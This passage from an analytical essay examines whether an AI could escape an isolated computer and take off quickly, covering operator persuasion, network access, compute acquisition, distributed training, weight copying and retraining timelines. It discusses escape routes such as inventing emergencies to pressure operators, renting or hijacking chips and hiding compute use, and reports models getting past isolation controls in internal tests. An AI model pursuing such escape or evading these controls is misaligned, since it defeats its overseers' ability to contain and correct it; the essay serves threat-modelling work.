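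Requiring two people to approve a connection could reduce the risk. If each has a 5 percent chance of giving in and they decide independently, the chance that both agree is 0.25 percent. But the chance is higher if the second person mostly trusts the first one's judgement, because the system then has to persuade little more than one person, and the first operator will be happy to pass on its arguments.

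### Who has network access now

The premise of an isolated computer only partly fits current AI. Many of the AI agents that companies sell today can browse the web as soon as a customer turns them on, because they need access to be useful for tasks such as booking travel or fixing a website. Operators granted this access for their own reasons, without being tricked, to systems far below superintelligence. Bostrom partly anticipated this when he wrote that a superintelligent AI would presumably be created in a highly networked world.

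In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI announced that its frontier (most capable) models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). According to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026), the models now use a stored copy of the web. This removes one of the best honest arguments a system could make for a connection, that it needs to look something up. The stored copy also gives an isolated system the large library that Bostrom's content overhang requires, so it could learn a lot without going online.

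OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models had got past isolation controls during internal tests and reached outside systems, so a system may not need to persuade an operator to gain access. In August, OpenAI responded by tightening permissions across its research systems and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). These operators restricted access after a warning even though doing so delayed their own work, which is at least mild evidence against the idea that operators are helplessly gullible.

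OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the training stops automatically. Because no operator makes that decision, the system would have to persuade someone who can change the rule, and that person may never talk to it. But this safeguard applies only during training. A company may keep a model offline for months and then give it to staff and customers with an internet connection, when it is more capable than it was at the start of the isolation.

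For the moment, the main protection may be that the systems can't do enough harm. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This is an informed judgement rather than the result of a long investigation, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. The review also concerns misalignment in general, and the limits METR has in mind are not in persuasion by text, where the models already beat the experts.

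## Whether a system could obtain enough computing power

A system with a network connection still needs useful hardware at the other end. Bostrom thought a program that ran on a PC could get this very cheaply, and that "a mere million dollars" would scale it up by a factor of thousands. He conceded that a program that needed a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

### What a million dollars adds

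If a PC costs $1,000, a million dollars buys a thousand more. The same amount would add 0.01 percent to a $10 billion cluster, which is a large group of computers that work together as one. Making that cluster a thousand times bigger would cost $10 trillion.

Bostrom noticed the problem in 1997, when the US government ordered a $94 million computer that would be only twice as fast as the existing record holder. He concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a very modest increase in computing power in the short term.

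Training a leading AI model today takes a supercomputer. Each frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia's widely used H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, so 100,000 would have cost $3.4 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of the most powerful cluster of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, at $7 billion, and finds that the cost of leading clusters was rising 1.9-fold a year. By May 2026, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center cost $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

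Running a finished model takes much less. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, consists of 671 billion learned numbers, or weights. At one byte each, they need the memory of nine H100s, which would have cost about $306,000 at the 2022 price. A million dollars would pay for hardware to run three more copies. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, which may need more chips.

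| Where the system starts | Cost of that hardware | Total hardware after spending another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| One PC | $1,000 | 1,001 times as much |
| Nine H100 chips | $306,000 | 4.3 times as much |
| A large cluster | $10 billion | 1.0001 times as much |
| A one-gigawatt data center | $38 billion | 1.00003 times as much |

Bostrom's arithmetic is right for a PC, but the strongest systems of 2026 are built in data centers. Running even one copy of a large model requires a server that costs as much as a house.

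### More copies, faster thinking or a better model

The kind of hardware a system needs depends on how the system would use it. The easiest use is running more copies of itself. Each copy needs access to enough memory to hold the model, but the copies can run in different buildings because they can work on separate tasks and exchange only their results. One group of chips can also store the weights once and use them for many tasks at the same time.

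Making a single copy think faster is harder, and spreading it across distant machines would slow it down. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer of the model before the next can begin. Suppose ten machines each held a tenth of the layers, and a message took 30 milliseconds to travel from one machine to the next. Each token would then take at least 0.3 seconds, and a thousand-token answer would take at least five minutes. A single good server could write the same answer in well under a minute.

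To think faster, a system would need better chips, or more chips with very fast links between them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so the number of calculations a chip can do is a poor guide to how well it runs a model.

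Fodor raises a more general version of this problem. Many algorithms gain little from extra processors until somebody finds a way to divide up the work, and he expects finding one to take a long time. The system could help, but at first it would have only the hardware it already had.

Training a better model is the most demanding use of computing power. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips analyze a batch of data, adjust the weights slightly and share the changes with each other, multiple times a second. Training also takes an enormous amount of compute, which has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

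Bostrom recognized that using extra hardware to improve the quality of a system's thinking was "less straightforward" than using it to run more copies or to run the system faster. A system that could get hold of scattered machines but not a large cluster would have to rely on its copies to find better algorithms.

### Would there be any hardware to spare?

Bostrom's hardware overhang exists only if the developers have left useful machines idle. Fodor thinks they wouldn't, because they would not want to "leave money on the table", so an AI that showed real promise would already be running near the limit of the available hardware. He finds it especially implausible that they would work on primitive machines for years, then suddenly scale up just as the system was ready to become superhuman. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace also thought that the hardware overhang had probably been used up already,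 and added that it would be a one-off gain.

AI companies' behavior strongly supports Fodor. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. Epoch AI reports that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. These companies would be very unlikely to leave their most promising systems on small computers.

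No company has all the world's chips, though. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the total stock of AI compute at 15.7 million H100 equivalents. If that stock has grown 2.6-fold since then, it is now about 40 million. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million.

A system that already used all of Colossus 2 could therefore increase its hardware only about 27-fold, or fewer than five doublings, by taking over every AI chip in the world. A system that started on one H100 could double its hardware 25 times. This makes Fodor's objection very strong against the idea that a frontier system could suddenly get a thousand times more hardware. The objection is weaker for a small system, but he argued that developers wouldn't keep their most promising system small.

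Fodor also leaves out what happens when training ends. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he takes cost estimates from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the first system able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can arrives around 2036. He calculates that the compute used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

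We can do the same calculation for DeepSeek v3:

1. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.
2. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so the same compute could produce about 44 trillion tokens.
3. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping would produce about 1.6 billion tokens a year.
4. Dividing 44 trillion by 1.6 billion gives about 28,000 copies running for a year.

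The real number would be lower, because chips running a model spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Karnofsky's figure is about ten thousand times higher because he assumes that training takes far more computing power relative to running a copy. His argument doesn't depend on the exact number, since even 28,000 copies would greatly enlarge a company's research staff if they were good at research.

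So developers can use every chip they have and still end up with a large overhang. But this overhang belongs to the developer, so it would help a takeoff inside a laboratory much more than one that starts on an isolated PC, where a downloaded model has no access to the cluster that trained it. To use that cluster for its own purposes, a system would have to take chips from work the company expected to see. Karnofsky thinks AIs might be able to hide this, but a company that is short of chips has a good reason to check what its AIs are doing.

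### Can home computers replace a data center?

In 1997, Bostrom described a project that aimed to get 10 trillion operations a second out of the home computers of a hundred thousand volunteers, nearly seven times the speed of the fastest supercomputer at the time. He noted that this approach worked best for tasks that were very easy to split up, such as trying every possible key to a code. Critics of the fast takeoff have objected that AI is harder to split up, because the computers would have to keep each other up to date over slow connections, and beyond some point they would spend more time on this than on useful work.

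The objection holds for the simplest way of training a model. Epoch AI considers training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Sharing a single update would take about eight days, and training takes about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last more than 5,000 years.

But researchers have found ways to train a model across many sites with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine the total changes they have made and start again. This cuts communication 500-fold with only a small loss in performance, which would bring the 5,000 years down to about ten. If the sites also sent each number in 4 bits instead of 32, and the two savings combined perfectly, the communication would take about 15 months.

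The loss grows as more sites join. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to get the same result. A home computer also can't hold a model as large as DeepSeek v3, so the participants would have to split the model itself among them. Pluralis Research has trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters (weights) this way on a network of volunteers' computers.

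The company Prime Intellect tested low-communication training on INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The sites worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then took 7 minutes to synchronize, so they lost only 16 percent of their time. This is good evidence that slow connections need not make distributed training impractical, at least for a model of that size.

Reinforcement learning is even better suited to scattered machines, because much of the work is generating the model's attempts at problems, which each machine can do by itself. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, and the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. But the company trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on centralized hardware.

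The bigger problem is the amount of compute. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the training run for xAI's Grok 4. The table shows how long different hardware would need to perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the Grok 4 run, even if communication took no time.

| Hardware | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One H100 at 30 percent of its maximum speed | 27,000 years |
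| Templar, the largest active training network Epoch AI found in 2025 | 18 years |
| Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, at its peak | 6.5 years |
| Microsoft's data center in Atlanta | 19 days |

Folding@home was at one point faster than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined, yet it had less than a hundredth of the computing power of one modern AI data center. Training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up with it in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030, because the networks used for such training would have trouble attracting enough hardware. It thinks they could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

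AI companies could use the same methods to connect their own sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training by online communities with no central point of control. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a ten-gigawatt training run divided among a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers. Distance alone is therefore not much of an obstacle, but each of those sites is a huge data center, and the company controls them all.

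An escaped system would have no such control. Unlike volunteers, who choose to join a network, people whose computers had been hijacked would try to remove the system once they noticed it. The old objection about bandwidth is now much weaker, and the system's main difficulty would be getting and keeping enough good machines.

### Renting chips

Renting would avoid most of the technical problems, since a cloud company's chips are already in a data center with fast connections. It would also provide more chips for the same money. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a million dollars would rent 1,000 of them for two weeks but buy only 29 at the 2022 price.

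A million dollars would rent 333,000 chips for an hour, more than a fifth of the number in Colossus 2. Lack of money is therefore a weaker objection to a takeoff lasting hours than to one lasting months. The system would instead have to find a cloud company with hundreds of thousands of chips idle at that moment. Keeping up with a leading laboratory for longer would bankrupt the system, since a million dollars lasts about 13 minutes at Anthropic's recent rate of spending.

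Karnofsky expects AIs that can do human-level work to earn money and spend it on more hardware. This is plausible, but Bostrom gave a reason the profits might be small. In a competitive market, he wrote, investors would bid up the price of hardware until running one more copy of a digital mind cost about as much as the copy could earn. A system with no competitors might make much larger profits, but an escaped system in 2026 would have many competitors, because AI companies already sell similar work.

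Cloud companies also check who their customers are, and they usually require a contract and ask about the intended use when someone orders thousands of scarce chips. Even a system with enough money would therefore find it harder to go unnoticed. Persuading one operator to provide a connection may not be enough, because the system would then have to satisfy the cloud company's staff, who have no reason to trust it.

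Controls on chips can be evaded. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That is more than enough to train a frontier model. The smuggling is weaker evidence about what a single program could do, because it depended on many people moving physical goods over several years.

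Scarcity may be the hardest limit, because it applies even to customers with money and a good reputation. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and three others make most of the specialized memory those chips need. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, when a Micron executive described the gap between supply and demand as the most significant he had seen in 25 years. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. However, building a gigawatt data center takes about two years. A system that needed computing power quickly would have to take capacity from other customers, who would notice the loss.

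### What happens as AI gets cheaper

All these obstacles would matter less if a very capable system could run on a PC, and AI of any given ability is getting cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 725-fold drop.

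If the price of running a model on $306,000 worth of chips fell 13-fold a year, it would reach PC level in a little over two years. But a price can fall because companies accept lower profits, which doesn't help the model fit on a smaller machine. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. They find that prices fall at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

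The technical improvements can be estimated separately. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. AI chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year. With the lower figure for algorithms, the combined improvement is about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, the move from $306,000 of chips to a $1,000 PC would take nearly four years.

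A direct comparison suggests that it happens sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. But small models may look better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. The lag may also have grown, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the performance gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, reopened in 2025.

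Although a fixed level of performance is getting cheaper to reach, the price of running the leading models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). A PC in 2028 may well run a model as good as the best of 2026, while the best models of 2028 need even more hardware than today's.

Bostrom's million-dollar claim could therefore become true of very capable systems, even ones at human level. But by then, AI companies would probably have been running equally capable systems in data centers for a year or more, in much greater numbers, and would have moved on to better ones. An escaped program could still multiply quickly and do a lot of harm, but unlike the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario, it would exist alongside many systems at least as capable. The main exception would be a long pause of the kind Bostrom warned about in 2026, which could let a PC catch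 up with the data centers.

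## How long each step would take

Some steps in the single-computer scenario happen once, and others repeat in every round of improvement. An operator has to connect the machine only once, so a month spent persuading the operator would add only a month to the total. But if each new version of the system takes three months to train, ten successive versions take two and a half years.

Steps can also overlap. For example, a system could plan what to do online before anybody connected it. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, discusses how far overlapping can help. Extra processors can take over any work that doesn't have to wait for something else, but they can't shorten the critical path, the longest chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. The length of a takeoff depends on which steps lie on that path.

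### Getting out

Nobody has measured how long an AI would need to persuade an operator to break a rule. Sandberg writes that the slowest participant in an interaction sets its speed. Even an operator who gave in to the first message would have to read it, decide and plug in a cable, which would probably take at least half a minute. An operator who needed a manager's approval might take days.

He also gives an example of how quickly people might have to make a terrible decision. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time to negotiate by phone, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves very little time to think. An AI could invent an emergency to put an operator under similar pressure. Fifteen minutes therefore seems reasonable for a quick success, but it is only a guess.

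The time needed to copy the system depends on its size and the connection speed. Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second.

| File | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A compact program of 1 gigabyte | 80 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| A 24-gigabyte model for a consumer graphics card | 32 minutes | 19 seconds |
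| DeepSeek v3 at one byte per weight (671 gigabytes) | 15 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

These figures assume nothing else is using the connection. A large model could send a small program ahead to rent machines, but the copy couldn't run properly until all its weights had arrived.

Copying a model within a data center can take only seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a method for sending new weights from the chips that train a model to the chips that run it. For models of up to a trillion weights, this took 1.3 seconds, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds using existing software. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), an update of about 260 gigabytes took 15 to 18 seconds. Network transfer to each receiving machine took only about 0.7 seconds of that, and most of the rest was spent gathering, converting and loading the weights. At 100 megabits a second, sending the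 same 260 gigabytes would take almost six hours, more than a thousand times as long as the whole update.

The copy also needs a machine to run on. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait for rented chips at about zero years, which is accurate enough for a company planning its budget but not for a takeoff that might last an hour. Google Cloud, for example, requires six hours to three days' notice for a reservation. A customer who wants only a few chips can often start them within minutes if the provider has some free.

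A small program could escape and start running elsewhere in less than half an hour, but a large model would more likely take between several hours and a few days.

### Editing a program or training a new one

In Bostrom's 2014 scenario, a program rewrites its own code and can run the new version almost immediately. Today's models can also rewrite code, but most of their ability comes from their weights, and improving those a lot usually requires training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says a leading model takes about three months to train. A comment from Epoch AI on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* gives a similar figure of up to 90 days for large runs, such as Meta's Llama 3 run.

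Frontier training runs have been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But very long runs are wasteful. A developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, and may overtake one who started earlier. Suppose that a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and that each run keeps the technology it started with. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of training proportional to:

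L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 per year, and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027.

By the same formula, the longest worthwhile training run would be shorter during a takeoff. It would be about six weeks if algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, and about seven seconds if they doubled every five seconds. A doubling time of seconds is therefore incompatible with anything like a present-day training run.

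Forethought modeled how much retraining would delay a software explosion. It assumed that AI had just taken over the research and that algorithmic efficiency was initially doubling about once a month, roughly ten times today's pace. In one of its main cases, efficiency has to double three times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to an r of 1.5 in the simple model of the software feedback loop.

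| Training in Forethought's model | Time until software improves without limit |
|---|---|
| No retraining needed | 5 months |
| Retraining, with a first run of 30 days | 10 months |
| Retraining, with a first run of 100 days | 16 months |

Real software would hit a limit before then, so these are the times a full explosion would take in the model. They are fairly consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 years for a takeoff, though that estimate uses different start and end points.

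The delay from retraining is much smaller if companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, using some of the gains in efficiency to train an equally good model in less time. Suppose that, without retraining, the pace of progress would double after five doublings of software efficiency. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which is used to make training twice as fast, so the acceleration takes only about 20 percent longer.

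Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the results depend heavily on how fast progress is at the start. Even its most extreme case with retraining takes more than three months. But that case starts with software taking about two weeks to double, so the model doesn't show whether a much faster start is possible.

Developers can improve an AI system without building a new model, by giving it better tools and instructions, making it run more efficiently or training it a little further. Forethought points out that such changes could allow a very fast takeoff if the gains were large enough. This is the strongest argument for a fast takeoff with something like present-day AI, but nobody knows whether the gains would be enough to reach superintelligence.

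Changing a system quickly doesn't necessarily improve it quickly. In a 90-day training run, DeepSeek v3 would be updated every 33 seconds, but it would take all 235,000 updates to finish training.

Checking that each change works also takes time. Sandberg notes that finding faults in software usually takes testing time proportional to the average time between failures. If a fault appears about once a week on one computer, a program that tests itself for a minute will almost certainly miss it. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would hit it about once a minute, which gives a system in a data center an advantage over one on a PC.

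### Waiting for new hardware

A system that has filled all the machines it can get must wait for somebody to build more. Epoch AI estimates these waits:

- about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips
- one to two years to build a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips
- about two years to expand a chip factory substantially
- four to five years to build a new leading-edge chip factory

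It reckons that each further tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait.

The figures for data centers have the best evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits and satellite images, but some later dates involve guesswork. For example, it normally assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

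Construction can go faster than this at a smaller scale. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, which is still too slow for what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff.

Computing power can grow more often than once every two years, even if a data center takes two years to build, because companies start the next one before the last is finished. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Ten doublings at that rate would take just under six years.

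Bostrom expected superintelligence to transform manufacturing and so radically shorten construction times. Faster construction could speed up the last part of a takeoff, or what came after it. But it can't explain how a system reaches superintelligence if the system needs the new factories first.

### Faster and more intelligent

Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times as fast as ours. Physics may allow this, since Sandberg estimates that the switches in today's computers would have to switch about 100,000 times faster before they started to break molecules apart. Signals between computers have much less room to speed up, because in optical fiber they already travel at about 70 percent of the speed of light.

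A very fast mind would therefore have to be small. Bostrom calculates that a brain can be no bigger than about 0.11 cubic meters if a signal has to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. An electronic mind whose signals travel at 70 percent of the speed of light could be about 1,000 kilometers across and still meet that limit. But if the mind ran a million times as fast and the time allowed for a round trip shrank in proportion, signals would have only 10 nanoseconds, and the mind could be only about a meter across.

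That would fit in a rack of servers but not in a data center. Parts of a larger system could each think very fast, but they would spend a long time, relative to their own speed, waiting for each other's signals. A signal takes about 0.2 seconds to travel through fiber to the far side of the Earth and back. A worldwide system that doubled its capability every five seconds would have time for only about 26 of these round trips per doubling. This doesn't rule out growth in seconds, but most of the work would have to happen locally.

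More speed might not bring much more intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. He considers an agent that speeds up while the world around it stays the same. The agent has more time to think about everything it observes, so it should make better decisions. But it also receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking, which may limit how much the extra speed helps.

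A program that already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly has reached a limit, and a faster computer would make it quicker but no better at the game. Hutter doubts that humans are close to a similar limit in the real world, though he can't rule it out. He also points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster.

Hutter's distinction matters for AI research because a faster researcher still has to wait for each experiment to finish, while a cleverer one might choose a better experiment or realize that it wasn't necessary. A takeoff in seconds would need a lot of this cleverness, because it would leave hardly any time for experiments.

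Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. He gives no calculation to support this, and Yudkowsky's evidence from chess programs counts against it. But if he is right, the system would have to persuade the operator before it became superintelligent, and the takeoff would include the time this took.

### Three versions of the scenario

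The table combines the steps for a small program that edits itself, a present-day model that needs retraining, and a system that already runs across a data center.

| Step | Self-editing program on a PC | Model that needs retraining | System across a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading an operator | 15 minutes (assumed) | 15 minutes (assumed) | Not needed |
| Copying | 80 seconds (calculated for an assumed 1 gigabyte) | 13 minutes to 22 hours (calculated for an assumed 1 terabyte) | 1.3 to 18 seconds (measured) |
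| Starting other machines | 5 minutes (assumed) | 6 hours to 3 days (from Google Cloud's notice periods) | Not needed |
| Improving | 50 seconds for ten doublings (assumed) | About 3 months for one successor (based on real training runs) | 5 to 16 months (modeled by Forethought) |
| Total | About 22 minutes | At least 3 months | 5 to 16 months |

The totals cover different amounts of progress. The PC program becomes a thousand times as capable, the retrained model produces one successor, and the system in the data center goes through a whole software explosion.

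For the PC program, the conversation takes up two-thirds of the total. Making self-improvement instantaneous would save only 50 seconds, but an operator who waited overnight before deciding would add hours. The result is less precise than it looks, because the step that makes this case so fast, a doubling every five seconds, has the least evidence.

If the model needs retraining, even the slowest copying and the longest notice period add only about four days to the three months of training. But this estimate assumes that the model has gained control of a cluster as large as a frontier company's. On 1,000 rented H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 27 years. An escaped model would have to steal much more compute, settle for a smaller successor or find improvements that didn't need a large run.

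In Forethought's model, the system in the data center still takes months because of the time needed for research and retraining, even when copying and starting up are instant.

### What each end of the range would require

A sequence of events that includes persuading a person could not finish in a few seconds. If the persuasion comes first, "seconds" can describe only the growth after the system gains access to more machines. In Bostrom's order, the system grows on the original computer before it starts persuading anyone, so "seconds" can describe only that initial growth.

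In either case, the system would have to improve by editing itself, without a long training run or new hardware. It would need to test each change almost instantly, using information it already had, and the improvements would have to continue for many doublings. None of this is physically impossible. But today's leading models don't work this way, and the measured times of a few seconds are for copying weights that took much longer to train.

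A takeoff would last decades only if improvements to software on existing chips ran out early and something slow held up every later round. If each round needed a new chip factory and couldn't start until the previous factory was running, ten rounds would take 40 to 50 years. Slow experiments in the physical world could have a similar effect, as More argued in 1998.

Ten doublings of computing power spread over 20 years would take two years each. The record for computing power at a single site has been doubling more than three times as fast. That pace could slow, since Epoch AI expected longer construction times to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. A takeoff could also last decades if each gain in intelligence required far more computing power than the last. If a system needed a billion times as much computing power to become superintelligent, reaching that level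 would take 30 doublings, or about 17 years even at today's pace.
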